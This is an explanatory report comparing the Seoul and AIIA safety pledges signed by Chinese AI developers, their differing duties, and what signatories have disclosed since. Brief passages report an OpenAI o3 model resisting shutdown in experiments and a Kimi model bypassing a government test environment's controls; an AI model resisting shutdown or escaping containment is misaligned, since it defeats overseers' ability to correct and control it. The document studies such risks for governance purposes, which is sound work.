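# Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments and whether they would survive a state-directed program

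## Two sets of pledges and the companies that signed them

Most of China's leading artificial intelligence developers have signed at least one of two sets of voluntary safety commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. A Chinese industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), published its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA commitments) in December 2024. Under both, companies promise to test their models for safety before release and to manage the risks they find. No law enforces either. Both assume that companies decide for themselves what to build and when to release it. If the Chinese government took over those decisions, it is far from clear which promises anyone could still keep.

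### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul meeting followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments including China's signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. In Seoul the hosts sought commitments from developers, and sixteen organisations signed. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks from its models and what it does when they appear.

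Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the list. In the press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), UK officials used its inclusion to present the signatories as covering the world's two biggest AI powers. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, contributed a very general statement on the need to align AI systems with human values. It doesn't mention a safety framework or any risk that Zhipu would refuse to take.

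On 7 February 2025 MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government had added four companies to the list. Two were American, Nvidia and Magic AI, and two were Chinese start-ups, MiniMax, which makes multimodal models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded. The four joined just before the deadline, the Paris summit, which opened three days after the report.

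### Zhipu

Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019 to commercialize their research. Its main products are the GLM (General Language Model) models. Zhipu sells access to them and also releases many as open weights, model parameters that users can download, run themselves and strip of safeguards.

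Zhipu's customers are largely other businesses. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (January 2025), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, ranked Zhipu third by market share among China's providers of language models to businesses. That ranking is well over a year old, and the market changes quickly. MLex named Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi among Zhipu's investors, and state-backed funds have also invested.

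Zhipu's Tsinghua origin may help explain why it signed in Seoul, but this is a guess, and Zhang did not give that reason in the statement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the university as the centre of the Chinese network that deals with foreign governments on frontier AI risk, and several of its professors have warned publicly of catastrophic outcomes. Zhipu would have been closer to these discussions than most of its competitors.

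### The domestic version

Three closely linked bodies are behind the AIIA commitments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial policy and technical standards for the sector. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under that ministry. AIIA is an industry alliance that works under the ministry's guidance, and CAICT serves as its secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, according to a CAICT announcement that the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) republished. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, states that the academy drafted the commitments and published them through the alliance.

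Seventeen companies endorsed the text on 24 December 2024, the date given in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The signature list at the end of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consists of legal names, some of which conceal famous companies: "Beijing DeepQuest", for instance, is DeepSeek, and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. Under their familiar names, the signatories were:

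- the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance (which signed through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine);
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- four older AI companies, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360;
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company, both of them state-owned.

Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both pledges. Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge first, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed the domestic one first and joined the Seoul list about six weeks later. Moonshot, a start-up whose reasoning model Singer mentions alongside DeepSeek's, signed neither.

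By July 2025 five more companies had joined the domestic pledge. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names them as the smartphone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models, so they extend the pledge to neighbouring industries without adding more of the developers it chiefly concerns. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, which appears to be its latest figure. China Daily (2026) reported that CAICT also counted more than 6,600 AI companies in China as of June 2026. The signatories are a tiny share of these, though they include most of the technically leading companies.

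In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released a second version of the pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 framework). It revises the sixth AIIA commitment and adds a seventh, on international cooperation. CnAISDA, which debuted at the Paris summit that February, is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international discussions, with few signs that it would test models at home, and they could not determine its exact relationship to the government. An official of China's state planning commission partly clarified that relationship at the Shanghai conference,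 where, according to Concordia AI, he said that the founding institutions had set up the network with government support.

It is less clear who signed the 2025 framework than who signed the original commitments. The framework's opening lines name the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists include no company. CAICT counts 22 signatories to the AIIA commitments of December 2024 and mentions the framework separately. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. These accounts are consistent if DeepSeek's 2024 signature still stands and the company took no part in 2025, but CAICT's count does not confirm this. It is safest not to treat a signature on the AIIA commitments as consent to the 2025 framework.

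### Why most Chinese companies stayed out of Seoul

Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit and that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", though he does not name a cause.

Singer suggests a reason the two texts differ, which may also bear on the absence. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, the levels of risk that a company says it will not accept unless it can reduce them. In Singer's reading, Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and fixed red lines could have looked too restrictive. A company that shared this view would have had reason to hesitate before signing. But Singer offers it as a possible explanation of the wording, not of who signed, and Zhipu signed despite facing the same government.

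Singer explains more fully why a domestic version followed. He argues that a governance idea lasts in China only if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches its own project shortly before it moves closer to an international one. His precedent is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, a couple of weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration. On his account, the AIIA commitments are the same move at the company level. He infers this from the timing and from the overlapping, in places identical, language, and cites no participant who describes the plan.

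Later events only partly support Singer's view. When he was writing in late January 2025, sixteen of the seventeen AIIA signatories had not signed the Seoul text, and he hoped that more Chinese companies would do so in Paris. Two of the sixteen, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed within days. The other fourteen had still not signed by September 2025, when CAICT counted 20 companies on the Seoul list, the original sixteen signatories plus the four added in February. The domestic pledge may have been a step toward the international one for MiniMax and 01.AI, but for the other fourteen it seems to have been a substitute.

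### What "voluntary" means here

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertake to act "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". Neither host government attached a penalty to the promises. The signatories of the AIIA commitments describe their pledge as industry self-regulation, and Concordia AI notes that it also lacks binding enforcement. Both pledges are therefore voluntary in the narrow sense that no law obliges a company to sign and no sanction is set for breaking the pledge.

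When a ministry's think tank drafts a pledge and invites companies to sign it, the companies have to consider how the ministry would view a refusal. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the AIIA commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Singer also traces China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drew up in 2019 and 2020. Companies that sign an AIIA pledge may therefore be agreeing to terms that will later become legal obligations.

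CAICT also asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety, according to Concordia AI. Companies can decline such a request, but doing so is harder because CAICT's staff work for a ministry that also writes standards for the industry. In the same month that the pledge came out, the ministry had set up a committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance.

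None of this proves coercion. Moonshot's absence suggests that a prominent developer can stay off the list, although it is not known whether CAICT ever asked it to sign. Neither Singer nor Concordia AI describes a company that refused and suffered for it. Signatories also influence CAICT. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks four of them, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and support. "Voluntary" is therefore best read as meaning that a company faces no legal penalty. We can infer very little from the word about how free the company felt.

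### State-directed programs and absorption

A state-directed program is an effort in which the government, rather than the company, sets the goals and deadlines for advanced AI and makes the release decisions. A government can fund a company, regulate it, hold shares in it or give it firm guidance through a ministry without running such a program. Even state ownership is not enough to meet the definition. China Mobile belongs to the state, but it falls outside the definition if its managers still choose which models to build and when to release them.

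Absorption, the process by which a company's AI work comes under such a program, can be partial. In the mildest case, a ministry might assign a company one model to build by a fixed date while the rest of its business continues unchanged. With greater absorption, officials might decide which of the company's models the public may use, or move its researchers and computing power onto state projects. In the most complete case, the company's laboratory merges into a state body, and the legal entity that signed the pledge may no longer control any frontier model.

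No one has established that any of the 22 signatories has been absorbed in this sense. If one were, what happened to its pledges would depend a good deal on how far along that range it had moved. A developer with a single state assignment would still have its own safety team and products, and the pledges would still apply to them. After a full merger, officials who had never promised to withhold dangerous models would decide whether to keep that promise.

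## What the pledges require of a company

The two pledges require much the same routine work and differ most on what a company must do if a model turns out to be too dangerous to release. Seoul signatories promise to withhold such a model, while the AIIA commitments contain no such promise.

### The Seoul commitments

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published has eight numbered paragraphs and a separate list of good practices. It covers only frontier AI. On a strict reading, that excludes models a few months behind the leaders, so a company with such a model could argue that the pledge did not apply to it. Nobody is responsible for deciding borderline cases.

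A signatory must assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment must cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. The company should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators, including its own government.

The company then sets its thresholds. It has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which ought to rule out wording too vague to test. But the text does not list the severe risks that need a threshold. On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared thresholds of their own. *Seoul Summit sees further developments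 in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says the severe risks they had in mind might include helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. China did not join their statement, so Chinese companies could not point to their own government's agreement on even these examples.

Next, the company describes the safeguards that will keep risk below its thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection for unreleased weights. It must also say what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing the model or release it only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

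This is the strictest promise in the Seoul and Chinese texts, but the company decides when it applies by picking the threshold, running the tests and judging whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model it expects to build would reach one.

The requirement to publish limits this freedom somewhat. Outsiders should be able to find the thresholds in the safety framework, which was due before the Paris summit of February 2025. A company may change its approach later, but it has to announce the change publicly and explain why. Raising a threshold to release a model would therefore break the pledge only if the company did it without telling the public.

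Signatories also promise to be open about how they carry out these commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, and commercially sensitive ones if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society. They should still share those details, as appropriate, with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI is China. Each company must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its models and checking that it follows its framework.

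The list of good practices is more varied. It includes red-teaming by both staff and outsiders, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm. Companies also pledge to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, guard against insider threats and study the risks frontier AI poses to society.

### The AIIA commitments

The AIIA text devotes more space to ordinary security work than to dangerous models. Each of the six commitments is a short paragraph in the English version, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

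Under Commitment I, a company appoints a leader responsible for safety and forms a specialised team to assess risks. It manages risk throughout development and deployment, sets "realistic" risk baselines and adopts "appropriate" safety measures when it open-sources a model. The company has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as realistic or appropriate. The Chinese wording in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) gives it at least as much freedom, with baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求) and "corresponding" (相应的) measures for open source. Concordia AI found that the first five commitments in the 2025 framework had not changed since 2024.

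Commitment II requires a company to have experts red-team each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, the experts give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where customers might use the model. The priorities don't include whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, though a company is free to test for that too.

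Under the data security commitment (III), companies agree to encrypt operational data, stop models from leaking private information and look for attempts to poison their training data. Under the infrastructure security commitment (IV), they agree to monitor their hardware and software, prepare a response to incidents and run regular penetration tests, which simulate attacks on their own systems.

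Under Commitment V, a company discloses its safety measures and explains its models' capabilities, suitable uses and limits. It can inform the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. Under Commitment VI, it studies risks at the frontier, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and publishes its findings.

No signatory promises to stop a release. Commitment I requires processes for reducing risk, and a sensible company might include delaying or cancelling a release among them. But a company that had a process and followed it would still comply, even if the process always ended in release.

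CAICT has pointed companies to frameworks stricter than the pledge. When it asked signatories to report on their work, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk, according to Concordia AI. In January 2026 it went further and advised developers to adopt criteria for frontier risks, which would determine how much risk a company accepts and what business it pursues. Its example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which CAICT describes as permitting the deployment only of models at medium risk or below. CAICT thus recommends something close to a duty to halt as good practice, but has not made it a term of the pledge.

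The table sets the main Seoul duties beside the nearest AIIA wording.

| Duty in the Seoul commitments | Nearest wording in the AIIA commitments | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Manage risk over the whole life cycle; red-team before each release or update | Yes, but with no focus on severe risks |
| Consider results from outside evaluators, as appropriate | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" | No |
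| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Partly |
| State how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Outline processes and measures for reducing risk | Partly |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | None | No |
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures, with no set document or date | Partly |
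| Give reasons in public for any change of approach | "Continuously improve and refine" the approach | No |
| Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Appoint a leader and a specialised team | Yes |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Monitor and test infrastructure, with no mention of weights | Partly |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | None | No |
| Help users recognise AI-generated content | None | No |
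| Report what models can do and where their limits lie | Explain capabilities, suitable fields and limitations | Yes |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Study frontier risks and publish the findings | Yes |

Some of the gaps matter little. The pledge omits the labelling of AI-generated content, but this changes nothing for users because CAICT lists labelling among the ordinary compliance tasks of a generative AI service in China. The lack of a threshold and a halt matters much more, because these are the only Seoul duties that could require a company to give up a product.

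The AIIA text is more demanding in other places. Singer points out that it has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure, and that its line on open source has no equivalent in the Seoul commitments. The AIIA requirement to test before updates is also useful because companies often improve a model several times after launch.

### One word for safety and security

Commitment II doesn't specify what a company should test for, and the Chinese wording adds to the ambiguity. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in its translation of a Chinese standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, that the standard's own English title uses "security". CSET's translator translated the word as "safety" in most places. A promise of *anquan* testing can therefore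 cover a model that escapes human control, a stolen database, or an answer that the Communist Party considers a threat to political stability.

Much of what Chinese companies already test for is political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standards, which use the term "red-teaming", have developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must address 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats support for Taiwan's democratization as undermining national unity.

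Ten of the 17 original AIIA signatories contributed to these standards. China Media Project concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what "safety" means in the pledge, with political security first. CAICT's January 2026 overview of industry testing offers some support for this conclusion. It describes AIIA's own benchmark as covering content security, data security and ethics. Its only examples of testing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability are foreign, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the American evaluation group METR.

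But the standards come from the internet regulator, while the pledge comes from a think tank under the industry ministry and never mentions socialist values. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, also warned in July 2025 that people could misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a risk the Seoul signatories would recognise. This suggests that *anquan* in the pledge covers more than censorship. Even so, a company could offer the content tests it already has to run as proof that it red-teams its models, and nothing in Commitment II rules this out.

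### What changed in the 2025 framework

The English title of the 2025 framework has "Security and Safety" where the AIIA commitments had only "Safety". The Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*, so the change clarifies the translation without adding a duty. Commitments I to V are the same in substance as in the AIIA commitments, including the "realistic" baselines and "appropriate" open-source measures. Neither document includes a duty to halt.

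The main revision is to Commitment VI. In 2024 companies promised to assess risks in new applications, "including potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. The revised version replaces that sentence with a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent its potential abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the framework defines neither phrase. Still, a promise to prevent abuse goes further than a promise to assess it, and it is the closest the Chinese texts come to the Seoul commitments' concern with severe misuse.

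Under the new Commitment VII, companies promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The commitment also covers public education, skills training and narrowing the global gap in access to AI. A company could satisfy much of it by sending speakers to conferences and running training courses.

The revision removed the words on "uncontrollable elements", which were the only direct reference to loss of control in the AIIA commitments. This is the change most easily over-interpreted, but it does mean that a company that accepted only the 2025 framework would have made no explicit promise to study loss of control. The new sentence does not replace the old one because it covers misuse, in which a person directs the system towards harm, rather than a system acting against its operator's wishes.

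This edit doesn't show that CAICT or the companies had stopped worrying about control. It also removed bias and discrimination, and nobody takes that as a sign that China has lost interest in algorithmic discrimination. The drafters may have wanted a shorter, more general paragraph. The January 2026 CAICT report discusses loss of control at some length, citing experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials. CAICT still counts signatories to the original AIIA commitments, so the 2024 wording presumably still applies to them.

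Government policy has since taken a similar approach. A Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes a May 2026 policy from the internet regulator, the state planner and the industry ministry. The policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

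On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, also issued a self-discipline pact on AI agents. *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, lists risk assessment, monitoring, control of behaviour and a circuit-breaker for abnormal operation among the pact's terms. These are meant to stop agents from exceeding their authority or running out of control. CAICT presents the pact as a way of carrying out government policy on agents, according to *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*, on the technology site IT之家.

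The subject of agents came back sixteen months later in a separate pact. This is weak evidence about the motive for the 2025 edit, because the drafters may not have planned the pact at the time. The pact also concerns agents in operation. A circuit-breaker can shut down a malfunctioning agent, but it doesn't help determine whether a company should have released the underlying model.

### A hypothetical model that can carry out cyberattacks

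Suppose a company has accepted all three texts. A week before it is due to publish the weights of a new frontier model, its testers discover that the model can break into a typical corporate network and disable it with almost no human help. This case is hypothetical but plausible. According to The Standard, researchers reported in 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had bypassed the controls of a British government test environment.

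Whether the company discovers this depends partly on which text it follows. Under the Seoul commitments it must assess severe risks before release, and it could hardly leave out cyberattacks in good faith. The AIIA commitments require red-teaming, but a company that tested only the priority subjects, such as medicine and law, could comply and still miss the problem. The 2025 framework adds a duty to assess abuse in frontier fields. A reasonable reader would take that to include hacking, but the company may decide otherwise. Under all three, the company picks the tests and decides how hard its testers try. Outsiders can check very little before the weights are public. After that, anyone with enough computing power can run the same tests, but attackers have the model too.

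The company now has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. As a Seoul signatory, it compares the result with the threshold in its published framework. If that threshold is the ability to attack a well-defended power grid unaided, the company might conclude that attacking an ordinary corporate network falls short of it. Outsiders could read the threshold and object that it is too high, but they couldn't confirm the test result unless the company let them run the test. Under the two Chinese texts, the company consults its own risk baseline, which it doesn't have to publish and which doesn't have to cover cyberattacks. A company that wanted a stricter line could find one in China. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that contains red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks.

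A company that concludes the risk is too high could train the model to refuse requests for attacks. This may be enough if the model runs on the company's own servers, where the company can also watch for suspicious use and block accounts. But if the weights are published, users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. The Seoul text requires the company to judge its safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and their removal is easy to foresee, so refusal training alone should not count for much. CAICT also warned in its January 2026 report that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source models. Yet a company could meet the AIIA commitment to take "appropriate" measures with only refusal training and a licence that prohibits hacking. The 2025 framework keeps that wording and promises to prevent abuse, but it sets no test of whether the prevention works. Outsiders can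 try to remove the safeguards only once they have the weights.

Instead of choosing between full release and none, the company could offer the model only through its own service, publish a weaker version, or let a small group of security specialists use it first. Any of these options would be compatible with the Seoul commitments if it kept the risk below the threshold. Chinese developers are familiar with staged releases of this general kind, as the GLM-5.3 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows.

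If none of them did, the Seoul promise would bar the company from publishing the weights, offering the model as a service or developing it further. Under the AIIA commitments, the company could publish on schedule because it would have done everything the commitments require: named a safety leader, red-teamed the model, taken some measure for open source and described the risks. The 2025 framework is harder to apply. Publishing a model that can disable corporate networks, with safeguards that users can remove, is hard to reconcile with a promise to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. A critic could fairly accuse the company of breaking its word. The company could answer that it had taken preventive steps and that the framework did not require it to withhold a model. There is no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

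Finally, the company has to decide what to disclose. A Seoul signatory commits to telling the public how it applied its framework, but it may leave out details that would help attackers. It should give those details to trusted actors where appropriate, including the Chinese government. The AIIA commitments and the 2025 framework call for information about the model's capabilities, limits and potential risks. A company could probably satisfy this with a sentence in the documentation warning that users might misuse the model for hacking, without publishing test results. CAICT has said it will use disclosure and testing to put the 2025 framework into practice, so it might learn more than the public.

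If the company releases the model, outsiders can compare its documentation with the model's behavior. They have much less evidence if the company cancels the release, because the pledges do not clearly require it to disclose a model it never launched. The public might then be unable to tell whether the company abandoned a dangerous model or never had one.

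## What the signatories have published since signing

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. Signatories of the AIIA commitments have done somewhat better, though they promised less. Eighteen of them described parts of their safety work in July 2025, but there is no sign that anyone checked the descriptions.

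### The missing frameworks

Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR, an American evaluation group, keeps a list of those that did, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An undated version of it names Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among seven signatories without a framework. That version probably describes the position around the deadline, because Nvidia is also among the seven, and METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a March 2025 comparison of published frameworks, already includes Nvidia's.

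At that point MiniMax and 01.AI had only just signed, while Zhipu had signed almost nine months earlier. But Nvidia and Magic AI, which joined at the same time as MiniMax and 01.AI, had both published frameworks by the end of March.

In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul commitments. They don't give evidence for each company, but their claim is consistent with METR's list. By December 2025, METR had moved Nvidia to the published group, but not Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

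By then twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The six others, which missed the deadline, were the three Chinese companies, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Only a small minority of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories missed it, but three Chinese companies are too few to show that being Chinese was the reason. Company size doesn't explain it well either, because Magic AI, a start-up, did publish a framework.

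The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* online in June 2026 covers twelve companies, none of them Chinese. However, it cites version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had already replaced with version 3.0. METR had evidently not updated the page for some time, so it might omit a framework published in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is better evidence. The Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade leading AI companies twice a year. The July 2026 edition, which draws on evidence up to 3 June, states that Zhipu "has no published framework". It does not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so METR's December 2025 list is the latest evidence on those two.

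### Zhipu's "published" framework

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu as a Seoul signatory that had published its safety framework and was still implementing it. But in a comparison of how companies govern risk that same month, the Institute wrote "No safety framework publicly found" for Zhipu under decision-making, audit and oversight (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The favourable entry probably came from Zhipu itself. In a survey the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, companies chose among four descriptions of their framework's status, one of which was "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", and the Institute's November entry used almost the same words. Neither the answer nor the entry gives a title, date or link for the document.

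Zhipu answered the Institute's survey for the July 2026 edition, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Institute still concluded that Zhipu had no published framework and advised it to publish one.

The November entry is therefore most likely wrong. No public Zhipu framework is known to exist, so there is no publication date, threshold or duty to halt to examine. Zhipu may have counted an internal policy or a general safety statement as a framework. Foreign researchers could also have overlooked a Chinese-language document, but Zhipu was answering the Institute's questions directly and could have sent it.

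Zhipu's survey answers are the fullest public account of what unpublished safety policies the company may have. Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator, though not the public, when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the Institute defined as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework. OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had no written requirement to notify anyone. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, the company has a threshold above which it will not release a model, which is close to the central Seoul promise. But only Zhipu, and perhaps its regulators, would know what that threshold is.

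The company also said that before releasing its flagship model it had tested versions fine-tuned to excel at dangerous tasks. Such tests are particularly relevant for a company that publishes its model weights. Zhipu named five areas: biology, chemistry, persuasion, cyber-offence and politics. It added politics, which was not among the Institute's options. It did not name the Institute's option "deceptive alignment and autonomy", which covers models that hide their aims or act on their own. These answers suggest that Zhipu's idea of a high-risk area combines the risks in the Seoul text with the concerns of China's internet regulator.

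Zhipu also said that in an emergency it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had a named incident commander and a 24-hour line to government agencies. It did not claim to have held a full live drill. A rollback works only for models on servers that Zhipu controls, because the company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

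Zhipu was more guarded about its staff and long-term plans. In the July 2025 survey it treated details of its safety teams as confidential, but by November it had told the Future of Life Institute that they had 20 to 30 technical staff. It said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. The next edition of the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk.

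None of this replaces a framework. The answers are short and mostly chosen from a list, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. But the Institute published them, so they do make some information public, and Zhipu has been more forthcoming than the other Chinese developers the Institute assesses.

In July 2026, the Institute's reviewers gave Zhipu an F for risk assessment and a D- for safety frameworks. The Institute attributes the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than its own efforts. Zhipu's overall score fell from 1.12 in December 2025 to 0.88, on a scale where a D is 1.0. The Institute added two measures between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, so the fall does not necessarily mean Zhipu's conduct got worse.

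### CAICT's disclosure exercise

Most Chinese companies have no safety framework, but the AIIA commitments do not require one. The signatories did agree to disclose their safety measures, and CAICT asked them to report by March 2025.

The results appeared in July 2025. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 typical practices, which AIIA put on a website for the pledge. The companies described how their work relates to the six commitments. The subjects CAICT lists include safety-team structure, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

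Twenty-two companies had signed by then, so about four did not take part. CAICT's report does not name the companies in either group. The number of practices is also low. One practice per company for each commitment would have made 108, but there were 43, an average of between two and three per company. This suggests that many companies skipped some of the commitments, though one entry may sometimes have covered several commitments, or CAICT and AIIA may have selected the best examples.

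CAICT's report does not quote any of the entries, but it uses signatories as examples elsewhere, and these give an idea of what Chinese companies tell CAICT about their safety work:

- China Mobile issued a guide to AI risks that covers its infrastructure, the services it provides and the ways people use them.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it, looking for flaws such as unauthorised access.
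- Tencent built a tool that scans about 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities.
- Alibaba set out the main compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property over a product's life.

This work is useful, and most of it matches the AIIA commitments. But the examples cover procedures and tools, not what the companies found when they tested their models or what results would have made them delay a release. CAICT presents Alibaba's compliance points as an example of a company setting red lines, but in the same passage its example for frontier risks is OpenAI. If any of the 18 companies had disclosed a comparable limit for cyberattacks or biological weapons, CAICT would have had good reason to mention it.

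CAICT does not describe any check on whether the disclosures were true. It suggests that the industry could in future promote testing through pledges, sandbox trials and cooperation with third parties, partly to ensure that companies' disclosures are accurate and effective in practice. This implies that such checks were not yet routine in January 2026.

CAICT and more than 30 other organisations run a safety benchmark with over a million test items. CAICT could use it to check whether a model refuses the requests that a company says it refuses. But CAICT would need access to the company's records to confirm that its safety team is adequately staffed or that it red-teamed a model before release.

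There is no sign that CAICT repeated the exercise in 2026. Its January report mentions only the July 2025 round. One set of disclosures can show roughly where companies stood seven months after they signed, but not whether they kept up the work as their models became more capable.

### The dispute over DeepSeek and the 2025 framework

The 2025 framework came out in the same month as the disclosures, and people soon disagreed about what it was. Elmgren, Singer and Guest treated it as a second round of commitments. Since DeepSeek was then China's best-known AI developer, its absence from the framework looked like a sign that its support for the pledge had weakened.

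A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article called this "highly misleading". The reader argued that companies had not signed the second round because it was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The text CAICT published reads as a set of commitments rather than a work plan. Its initiators promise to treat it as their code of conduct, and it has no schedule or division of tasks, which a work plan would normally include.

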